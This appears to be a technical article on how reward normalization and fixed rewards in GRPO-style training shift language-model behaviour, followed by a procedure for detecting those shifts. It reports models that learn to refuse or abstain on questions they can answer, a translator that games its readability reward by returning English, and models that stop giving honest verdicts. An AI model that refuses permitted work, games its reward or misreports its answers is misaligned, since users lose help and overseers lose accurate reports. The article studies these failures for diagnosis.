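Suppose helping with a harmless request earns a reward-model score of 3, helping with a harmful one earns a hard-coded −5, and refusing earns a hard-coded 0. If the policy estimates the chance of harm as h, the expected reward for helping is 3(1 − h) − 5h, or 3 − 8h, so refusing has the higher expected reward once h is above 38%. Subtracting 2 from the reward model's scores, but not from the two fixed rewards, changes the expected reward for helping to 1 − 6h and lowers the threshold to 17%. If the average score of 3 is subtracted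 instead, refusing is better at any chance of harm above zero. It is also better on plainly harmless requests whenever the policy's best answer would score below average. Doubling the original scores without changing the fixed rewards raises the threshold from 38% to 55%.

The reward model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, which can also affect how often the policy refuses. If that constant happens to be lower for legal questions, a fixed reward for refusing will produce more refusals on them, even if the answers are just as good and no more dangerous than those to other questions.

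The way behavior spread between inputs in the trivia and coding runs suggests that a strong push to refuse harmful requests could also raise refusals on similar harmless ones. A policy that refuses nearly all of those harmless requests would rarely sample the helpful answers that could correct it.

An engineer can avoid the unintended shifts by collecting all the rewards before centering or scaling them over the whole batch, because every outcome then gets the same constant and scaling factor. This doesn't remove differences between prompts, which require the reward model to score refusals too, so that a prompt's constant applies equally to helping and refusing.

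## Several rewards added together

Many training rewards for language models are sums. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. The reward adds a term for a right answer, a term for the required format, another model's grade for the reasoning, and a term that falls as the reasoning gets longer. GRPO then standardizes the total. The designer's weights are supposed to set how much of one term is worth giving up for another, but the update often weights the terms differently.

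### The reward with the largest spread

Subtracting the group mean cancels anything that all responses earn, so each reward affects the update only through its differences within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in a large group the correlation between one reward R_i and the GRPO advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

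where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. For uncorrelated rewards this is just σ_i/σ. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly follows the second. Dr. GRPO has the same problem, because dividing by σ doesn't change a correlation within the group.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, and the sentence scored 0.99 for readability. To fix this, they standardized each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The model trained this way scored 0.69 for readability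 and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time, but preferred those of the GRPO model only 36% of the time.

A reward's large spread can also be pure noise. In a bandit task from the same paper, three rewards largely agreed on which of 50 actions was best, but one was far noisier than the others. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly because that reward's noise dominated the sum.

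### A tie-breaker at full force

Suppose eight responses to a prompt are all correct and get a reward of 1, but the four longer ones lose 0.01 as a tie-breaker. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so normalizing with them gives the short responses an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A group with four right answers, four wrong ones and no length penalty gets the same advantages, so a correct response that is slightly too long in the first group is penalized as much as a wrong answer in the second.

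When correctness varies, the penalty has little effect. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong, and two of each are long. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, so being long lowers an answer's advantage by 0.02, while being wrong lowers it by 2. The same penalty of 0.01 has a hundred times as much effect on the solved prompt. The small constant that most code adds to the standard deviation hardly helps, since a constant of 0.0001 only reduces the size of the advantages on the solved prompt from 1 to 0.98.

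The same happens with prompts that the model always fails, so it learns to give shorter wrong answers. With a right-or-wrong reward alone, groups of answers that are all wrong or all right would provide no training signal. A length penalty gives these groups a signal based only on length, provided the answers' lengths differ enough to change the penalty.

Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help either, because it cancels, like the per-step penalty for language agents. If every response in a group is equally correct and each token costs the same amount, then

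$$A_i = -\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where ℓ_i is the length of response i, and the other two symbols are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves this for pairs of wrong answers. It also concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge, which can't be right, because in a group of two the standardized advantages are always +1 and −1. What grows is the push per token of difference. Answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get the same advantages as answers of 1,000 and 2,000.

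Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared two strengths of a published penalty that applies only to correct answers.

| Training | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 87.2 | 5,788 | 41.0 | 12,885 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 76.0 | 1,349 | 41.4 | 9,544 |
| Penalty weight 0.2 | 60.5 | 1,265 | 41.3 | 10,412 |

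Making the weight twenty times as large barely changed answer length but lowered the MATH-500 score further. Scores fell only on MATH-500, the easier benchmark. Both results fit the arithmetic, since easy problems produce more groups in which every answer is right and only length varies.

Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, instead of subtracting a penalty. A wrong answer then gets a reward of 0 at any length, so the model can't increase its reward by shortening a wrong answer. Their version scored 88.7 on MATH-500 with 2,405 tokens. It's not obvious why it did so much better on easy problems, because the multiplied rewards in an all-correct group still differ only by length, and standardization still enlarges that difference. They chose the strength of the factor so that typical good responses would keep a positive advantage, which may partly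 explain the improvement.

### Differences too small to mean anything

A length penalty at least measures something the designer cares about. Standardization enlarges meaningless differences just as readily.

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained models to stop revealing facts about particular people, such as Tony Blair, without simply refusing. One of their rewards gives 0.4 for avoiding a list of forbidden terms, plus up to 0.6 according to a classifier's confidence that the response isn't a refusal. They round the classifier's score to two decimals so that tiny fluctuations between responses don't become training signal, but this only makes the problem rarer. Scores of 0.981 and 0.984 both become 0.98, so the difference between them produces no training signal. But 0.984 and 0.986 become 0.98 and 0.99, and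 that difference produces a signal of nearly full strength.

Averaging many votes creates the same difficulty. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation lists, where the reward can be the share of people who named a recommended item. With per-group division, if only one list in a group contains an item that one of 40 people named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoided this. A different model trained normally with per-group division and a control on length, so the failure is a worst case.

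*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards that favor different answers can also nearly cancel, leaving only a small difference in total reward. If a right but long answer earns 1 in total and a wrong but short one earns 0.99, standardization turns the 0.01 difference into advantages of +1 and −1.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

Let S be the sum of the rewards r_k, weighted by w_k. The table applies four formulas to the length example. Correctness is worth 1, and long responses get a length reward of −1 with a weight of 0.01. The entries are differences in advantage, and the fixed deviations s_k are both 0.5.

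| Method | Advantage | Short minus long, all right | Short minus long, half right | Right minus wrong, half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the sum | (S − mean S) / std S | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Standardize each reward, then add | sum of w_k (r_k − mean r_k) / std r_k | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Fixed statistics | sum of w_k (r_k − mean r_k) / s_k | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| No division | S − mean S | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

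Standardizing the sum preserves the order of responses within a group, since a higher total always gets a higher advantage. But it discards information about how much a difference on one prompt matters relative to a difference on another.

Standardizing each reward keeps the length tie-breaker small only if the designer applies its 0.01 weight after dividing by the standard deviation. If the length reward already includes the 0.01, the division cancels it, and length counts as much as correctness everywhere.

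This method also changes the relative weight of the rewards from group to group. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one earns reward A, worth 1, and four others earn reward B, worth 1.4. The response with A gets an advantage of 2.65 − 1.4 = 1.25, and those with B get 1.4 − 0.38 = 1.02. The response with the lower total has the higher advantage because A happened to be rare in this group. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that equal totals need not get equal advantages under this method. It counts this as a benefit because the advantage keeps detail that a single total discards, but it is a drawback for a designer who chose the weights carefully.

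*GDPO* uses this method and then standardizes once more over the batch. On mathematics problems with an equal reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME, against 23.1% for GRPO and 29.8% before training. Under both methods, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, so the cancellation of weights in GRPO can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think the length reward was much easier to earn.

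Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, where it scored 55.4% before training and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time.

| Length reward | GRPO: right | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: right | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

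*What Broke & Why* recommends the same condition for all secondary rewards, after four failed attempts with variants of GDPO. One attempt crashed and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against the method. But the paper's explanation, that the other rewards diluted the correctness signal, fits a formula from Ichihara and colleagues. If K rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is about 0.45 for correctness when there are five rewards.

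Using fixed statistics to normalize each reward keeps the rewards' relative weights from shifting during training. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample responses from their medical model before reinforcement learning starts and record each reward's mean and standard deviation. They normalize with these values throughout training and clip the results at five standard deviations. Apart from the clipping, this only shifts and scales each reward by constants, so the objective stays the same throughout training.

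However, the frozen statistics reflect what the model did at the start. If it drew a table in 1% of its answers, a reward of 1 for a table and 0 otherwise would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. An answer with a table would then score almost ten standard deviations above the mean, clipped to five, and would keep that inflated score even after tables became common. Xu and colleagues also pass the combined reward to GRPO, which in its usual form standardizes the sum again, so a tie-breaker can still produce full-sized advantages on solved prompts.

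They also tried adjusting the weights during training so that every reward contributed equally, but training oscillated. When formatting improved, its weight dropped and formatting got worse again, which raised the weight. Training was steadier with a scheme that, among other changes, gave more weight to rewards far below their targets. On 100 hard medical questions, the model trained with this scheme made 9 severe errors, compared with 21 for the model trained with equal contributions. Both schemes used frozen statistics, so the comparison doesn't show how much the freezing helped.

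**Not dividing** preserves the designer's weights both within and between groups, but it also preserves any mismatch in scale between the rewards. This may explain why the policy trained without division in *GDPO* never learned the required format, since the format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the correctness reward from −3 to 3. Standardizing the sum would have scaled format differences up to unit variance in groups where correctness didn't vary, which would have helped the policy learn the format.

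### Diversity bonuses

Some rewards depend on the other responses in the group. For example, a designer who wants varied answers might give each response a bonus equal to λ times the share of the other responses that differ from it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that with such rewards, even subtracting the group mean changes the objective.

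With two responses, either both get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the mean removes it. In a larger group, an unusual response also raises the bonuses of the others. The true gradient credits the response for this, but GRPO penalizes it, because the others' higher rewards raise the mean. In a group of K responses, the bonus keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is a third at K = 4 and always less than half.

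Dividing by the standard deviation then changes the result again. Gao and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with λ = 1. According to their formula, the policy that maximizes this reward picks the best option 54% of the time. The table shows how often GRPO's final policy picks it.

| Group size | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
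| Predicted, without the division | 100% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| Predicted, with the division | 100% | 68.6% | 81.4% | 71.3% |
| Trained model, with the division | not run | 69.5% | not run | 71.7% |

The division changed the share by up to 0.19, and the trained models were within 0.01 of the prediction. In this task, the division happened to bring the policy closer to the intended 54%, but only at some group sizes.

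It didn't help on a more realistic task, where the model had to reproduce the spread of survey answers in different countries. The untrained model's squared error was 0.20. With groups of four, GRPO ended at 0.18 without the division and 0.21 with it. With groups of two, it ended at 0.49 without the division and 0.51 with it, because the model nearly always gave the majority's answer.

Gao and colleagues propose crediting each response with the change it causes in the whole group's reward. This reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.08 at every group size they tried. For a simple bonus like the one above, leaving out the division and multiplying λ by 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 for groups of four, gives the same expected update. No multiplier works for groups of two, because the bonus has already cancelled out.

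## How to detect an unintended shift

Most of the shifts described so far would not show up on a plot of average reward. Researchers found them with other checks, usually one or two per study, which a training team can combine into a procedure. The checks that are easiest to run come first because they need only arithmetic and a saved batch of responses.

### Finding the rewards that stay put

The team first lists every way a response can end and the reward for each, including refusals, missing end tokens, formatting errors and crashes in the grader. It then runs the complete reward code on a saved batch with an example of each ending, adds 1 to the main reward, and runs the code again. Every response's reward should rise by exactly 1. If a response's reward doesn't, it includes a hard-coded value or has hit a clipping limit. Doubling the main reward should also double every response's reward.

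This check needs repeating whenever the reward model changes. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the summarization project, they trained reward models with four random seeds at each size. At 2.8 billion parameters, the models' average scores on the validation summaries had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. A fixed reward of −1 for a missing end token could therefore be a penalty with one of these models and a bonus with another.

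Implementations of the same method can differ. By default, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source training program, divides advantages by the group's standard deviation but not by each response's length, and it sets β, the KL penalty coefficient, to zero. The original GRPO divides by both and includes a KL penalty. The team should write down the formula its version uses.

Normalization can also leave an offset on each step. If the normalization code changes a token's reward from 0 to another value, each extra token adds that value to the total reward. In the earlier summarization example, the rewards averaged 0.07 per token with a standard deviation of 0.63, and whitening left an offset of −0.041. The same function has a setting that doesn't add the mean back, which makes the offset larger, at −0.07/0.63, or −0.11 per token. Ten extra tokens then lower the total by the equivalent of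 0.7 points of the original score, compared with 0.26 before.

### Small tasks with known answers

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small tasks for testing programs that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. It compares the tasks to software unit tests because each task is fast and checks a single property.

Two of the tasks test for survival and termination bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode immediately.

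A program needs to pass both EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, because a biased program can score perfectly on one. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, the imitation method with a discriminator, using 15 seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing only one task or one implementation would have led to the wrong conclusion about GAIL.

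For an ordinary training program that receives these rewards directly, the pattern of results suggests where to look.

| What the trained agent does | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Continues at +1, stops at −1 | None, this is correct |
| Continues in both tasks | Something adds a positive amount at each step |
| Stops in both tasks | Something adds a negative amount at each step |
| Shows no preference in either | Something subtracts the average reward at each step |

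With rewards of this size, the tasks would not reveal an offset of −0.02 per step, because it only lowers +1 to +0.98. Shrinking the rewards to +0.01 and −0.01 would reveal it, because the offset would make both rewards negative and the agent would stop in both tasks.

These tasks don't test how a program averages over tokens, but an equally small task could. Suppose the program writes the first symbol, either A, which earns a reward of 1, or B, which earns 0, and every group contains both symbols. The policy chooses only whether to stop after 10 tokens or 100. Length has no effect on the reward, so the policy should not drift consistently toward either choice. But GRPO's division by response length would make responses shorter after A and longer after B.

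### Pairs of runs that should agree

Theory identifies changes that should make no difference to the policy a large language model learns, even though nobody knows in advance what that policy should be. Software testers call this kind of expectation a metamorphic relation. It specifies how a program's outputs for two related inputs should compare, and testers can check it without knowing the correct output for either. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, notes that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

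Two relations can help detect an unintended shift. Training on rewards r + c should give the same policy as training on r, if the program adds the constant c once per response, whatever the outcome. Training on 2r with a KL coefficient of 2β should also give the same policy as training on r with β, because doubling both only doubles the objective.

Doubling the objective also doubles the gradient. With plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate compensates for this. Adam divides by the recent gradient size, so its learning rate can stay the same. With either optimizer, any fixed limit on the gradient's size and the weight of any bonus for randomness have to double.

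Both comparisons can start with a single update on one saved batch, which takes minutes. With RLOO, GRPO or Dr. GRPO, adding c to the rewards should leave the gradient unchanged except for rounding error. A moderate c is best because the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds 1,000 and 1,001 to the same number. GRPO fails the second comparison by design, since standardization cancels the doubling of the rewards but not of β.

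With PPO, the first updates on r and r + c will differ because the value network has not yet adjusted to the shift. To check whether this lag explains the whole difference, the team can add c to the value network's output at the start of the shifted run. If the difference disappears, the lag caused it. If it remains, some hard-coded reward or limit probably was not shifted.

Runs that agree may still share a bias. GRPO passes the test with r + c exactly, even though it changes the objective by dividing by the standard deviation and by response length. Only a test that varies the suspected step, such as the task with symbols A and B, can detect this kind of bias.

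Two runs can also look matched when their objectives differ. Hou trained a model with a grader whose verdicts were flipped 10% of the time. On average, this turns a reward r into 0.8r + 0.1, a change of scale and offset that Hou argues standardization and Adam remove exactly. Two runs with this grader kept 91% and 106% of the accuracy gain from the exact grader. But the flipped rewards are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink by a factor of 0.8. In large groups, the flips reduce the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate by a fifth and that of a prompt with a 5% success rate by half. The two graders therefore train slightly different objectives, even though average accuracy hardly differs.

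### How many runs a change in length needs

After the first update, two runs with identical settings diverge because they sample different responses. In Hou's standard run, average response length grew 27% with one seed (from 107 to 136 tokens) and 19% with the other (from 106 to 126) under the same reward. A 10% difference between one run with an offset and one without would therefore be very weak evidence that the offset had an effect.

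Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of runs in each arm of a comparison:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Verma warns against estimating σ from the variation between checkpoints of one run or from the uncertainty due to a small test set, because neither measures how much separate runs differ.

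Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, provide suitable data. They trained two models with three seeds each, using GRPO and their own variant, which keeps mostly short right answers and long wrong ones for the update. Under GRPO, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 2,095 tokens with a standard deviation of 245, or 11.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 9,256 with a standard deviation of 1,076, or 11.6%. To detect a 10% change at a spread of 11.7%, the team needs

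$$n \approx 15.7 \times \left(\frac{11.7}{10}\right)^2 \approx 21.5$$

which means 22 runs with the offset and 22 without. The table gives the number per arm for this spread and two others.

| Spread between runs | 5% change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 34 | 9 | 3 |
| 11.7% | 86 | 22 | 6 |
| 17.0% | 182 | 46 | 12 |

The highest spread comes from Chen and colleagues' proposed variant on the smaller model. The lowest comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where three runs of one recipe for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model produced reasoning of 132, 148 and 152 words. Each spread is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. The smallest entries in the table are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. With three runs per arm and a spread of 11.7%, a team could reliably detect only changes of about 35% or more.

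The spread between runs differs for other measures. In the GRPO runs of Chen and colleagues, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so eight runs per setting would be enough to detect a one-point change. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports similar spreads for models trained to write code, about 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion parameters and at most about half a point at 32 billion. But in the low-resource-language runs, accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds, and the share of responses that never gave the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A team therefore has to measure the spread of each quantity it cares about, ideally before comparing settings.

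Few teams have the budget for 44 full runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the spread between runs, so halving the spread cuts that number to about a quarter. Using the same prompts in the same order for both arms may reduce the spread, though the runs soon start to produce different responses. If the spread is still too large, the team can rely on the single-update tests to detect small effects and use full runs only to rule out large ones.

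### What to log during training

The Hugging Face program logs the average length of all responses, the average length of those that terminate, and the share that are truncated. It doesn't list length separately for right and wrong answers, which is the split that matters most for detecting a length bias.

Suppose right answers average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, and the model is right 40% of the time. The overall average is 2,200. If accuracy rises to 70% and nothing else changes, the average falls to 1,600, although neither kind of answer became shorter. If wrong answers also grow to 5,000 tokens, the average is 2,200 again, and a plot of average length shows no change.

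Even after splitting by correctness, the average length of wrong answers can rise just because the model improves. The questions it gets wrong are increasingly the hardest ones, which tend to get long answers. So the team should also compare lengths question by question on a fixed set.

Truncation can also distort the average response length. If more responses hit the length limit, the average length of those that finish can fall even as the policy shifts toward longer responses. Chen and colleagues found that at most 0.1% of responses reached their limit, so truncation didn't explain the shorter average.

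Measuring refusals also requires a fixed set of questions that the model answered reliably before training. The team should also track a set that the model ought to decline. Bottman and Oblomkov note that in their coding task, a model that called every program buggy would score 100% on the buggy ones, so they also report the share of correct programs that the model calls correct.

The share of silent groups, in which every sample gets the same reward, shows how much of the batch provides no reward signal. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), which covers GRPO for image-generating diffusion models, lists a share that stays above 0.5 as a warning sign. A fall in the average within-group standard deviation of rewards usually appears earlier. For language models, a change in the share matters more than its level, because more than half of small groups can be silent before training starts.

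The team should separate groups whose responses all receive the same reward by cause, since a group of all correct answers is a success but a group of all refusals may indicate a collapse. It should also compute the share of such groups for each reward component. Even a tiny length penalty makes the total reward vary within almost every group, so the share based on total reward drops to nearly zero even when correctness no longer varies within any group.

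Finally, the team can compute the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty separately on a fixed batch. If the penalty is part of the reward, this means computing the advantages once from the scores and once from the penalties, and dividing both by the same standard deviation if the method standardizes. Che and colleagues found that the KL penalty never cancelled more than 0.8% of the reward gradient. A team could tell from this number that the penalty wasn't holding the policy near its starting point.

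A KL gradient near zero can mean that the policy is still at the reference, or that it has moved so far toward one choice that the penalty no longer pulls it back. Only the size of the KL divergence distinguishes the two cases. The Hugging Face program doesn't log the divergence when β is zero, so the team has to compute it separately.

### When a rising reward hides a collapse

The average reward can rise just because the model answers less often, as in the abstention runs. If a model earns −0.5 on average when it answers and 0 when it abstains, cutting its answer rate from 90% to 10% raises the average reward from −0.45 to −0.05 without improving any answer. Logging the answer rate and the average reward per answer separately reveals this, because the first falls while the second stays at −0.5.

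When a policy is trained on several rewards, gains on the easy ones can offset a loss on the one that matters. Verma describes a search agent whose training reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had improved on secondary rewards, such as lower cost.

Validation should use the best available grader, whatever reward the model trains on. Scoring held-out questions with the training reward can miss an unintended shift. In Hou's runs with a reward for format alone, the validation code at first reused that reward and reported an "accuracy" near 100% for all 80 steps. Under the exact grader, the final accuracy of the two runs was 26% and 22.5%.

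A flat reward is also ambiguous, because the model may still be improving. In Verma's runs, the training score trailed the model's real ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were no reason to stop. If most groups are silent and held-out accuracy is also flat, waiting is unlikely to help, and the team should change the questions or the reward. The lag will differ between set-ups, and Verma recommends measuring it before using it in a stopping rule.

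### Telling lost ability from a changed disposition

When a trained model refuses more often, it may have lost the ability to answer, or it may only be refusing questions it can still answer. Forced answering distinguishes these cases. The program blocks the refusal or writes the opening of an answer, then lets the model continue.

Che and colleagues did this 256 times for each of their 500 test questions, then calculated a lower confidence limit for the model's accuracy on each one. Above 82% accuracy, answering has a higher expected reward than not answering. In the three runs, the lower limit was above 82% at every checkpoint they tested for 461, 433 and 432 questions, although the trained models almost never chose to answer.

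Forcing an answer was easy because their model's first token determined whether it answered or abstained. When "I don't know" comes at the end of a long response, there is no obvious place to intervene, and imposing an opening such as "The answer is" may cut off reasoning the model needed. The team should force answers from the original model in the same way. If both models lose the same amount of accuracy, the intervention caused the loss.

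If forced accuracy has fallen by more than that, the knowledge may still be present in the network. Before reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. On one of their logic tasks, the probe still recovered the true answer after the model had stopped giving honest verdicts. This shows that the information survived, but not that the model could use it.

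### Isolating the cause

To find out which part of the reward caused a change, the team can set one part's advantages to zero and retrain with everything else the same, including the random numbers. Che and colleagues used this test to trace the collapse to the hard questions. When the reward is a sum, the same test could remove a length penalty's contribution to the advantages. The program should compute the group's standard deviation before removing that contribution. Otherwise the weights of the remaining rewards also change, and the comparison no longer isolates one cause.

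If removing one part of the reward makes the shift disappear, that part was necessary for the shift, but perhaps not sufficient. Training with only that part's advantages tests whether it is sufficient.

Rewarding the model at random tests whether a change depends on what the reward measures or only on how much reward the model gets. In the control that Bottman and Oblomkov call a lottery, the program rewards an honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward for an honest verdict is the same at the start, but the model can't increase it by getting better.

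They also recorded a prediction before one of these comparisons, which makes an unexpected result harder to explain away. On the harder logic task, the expected reward for honesty was 92% of the guaranteed reward. They gave each run with a real checker a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered fully, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Since both groups started with the same expected reward for honesty, the gap must come from the checker responding to the model's actual answers.

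Training with random rewards can also help detect unintended shifts in response length, but it can't detect the bias from GRPO's division by length. If a coin flip sets each response's reward regardless of content, the advantages average zero at every length, and dividing them by length still gives an average of zero. A consistent drift in length under random rewards would suggest another cause, such as a per-token offset, clipping or the KL penalty.

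### Comparing quality at equal length

A change in length can also look like a change in quality, as it did when whitening seemed to make summaries worse. Huang and colleagues accounted for this by plotting a model's win rate with the judge against the ratio of its summary's length to that of the human-written one.

Such a plot can mislead if the two models write long responses to different prompts. A terse model's longest summaries may all come from complicated posts, while a wordy model writes at that length about everything. It's safer to compare responses to the same prompt that are close in length, or to ask both models for a given length. For reasoning models, the team can stop both at the same number of tokens, force an answer, and repeat at several limits. A model that is ahead at every limit makes better use of the same number of tokens, while one that is more accurate only when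 allowed to write more gets its advantage from the extra length.
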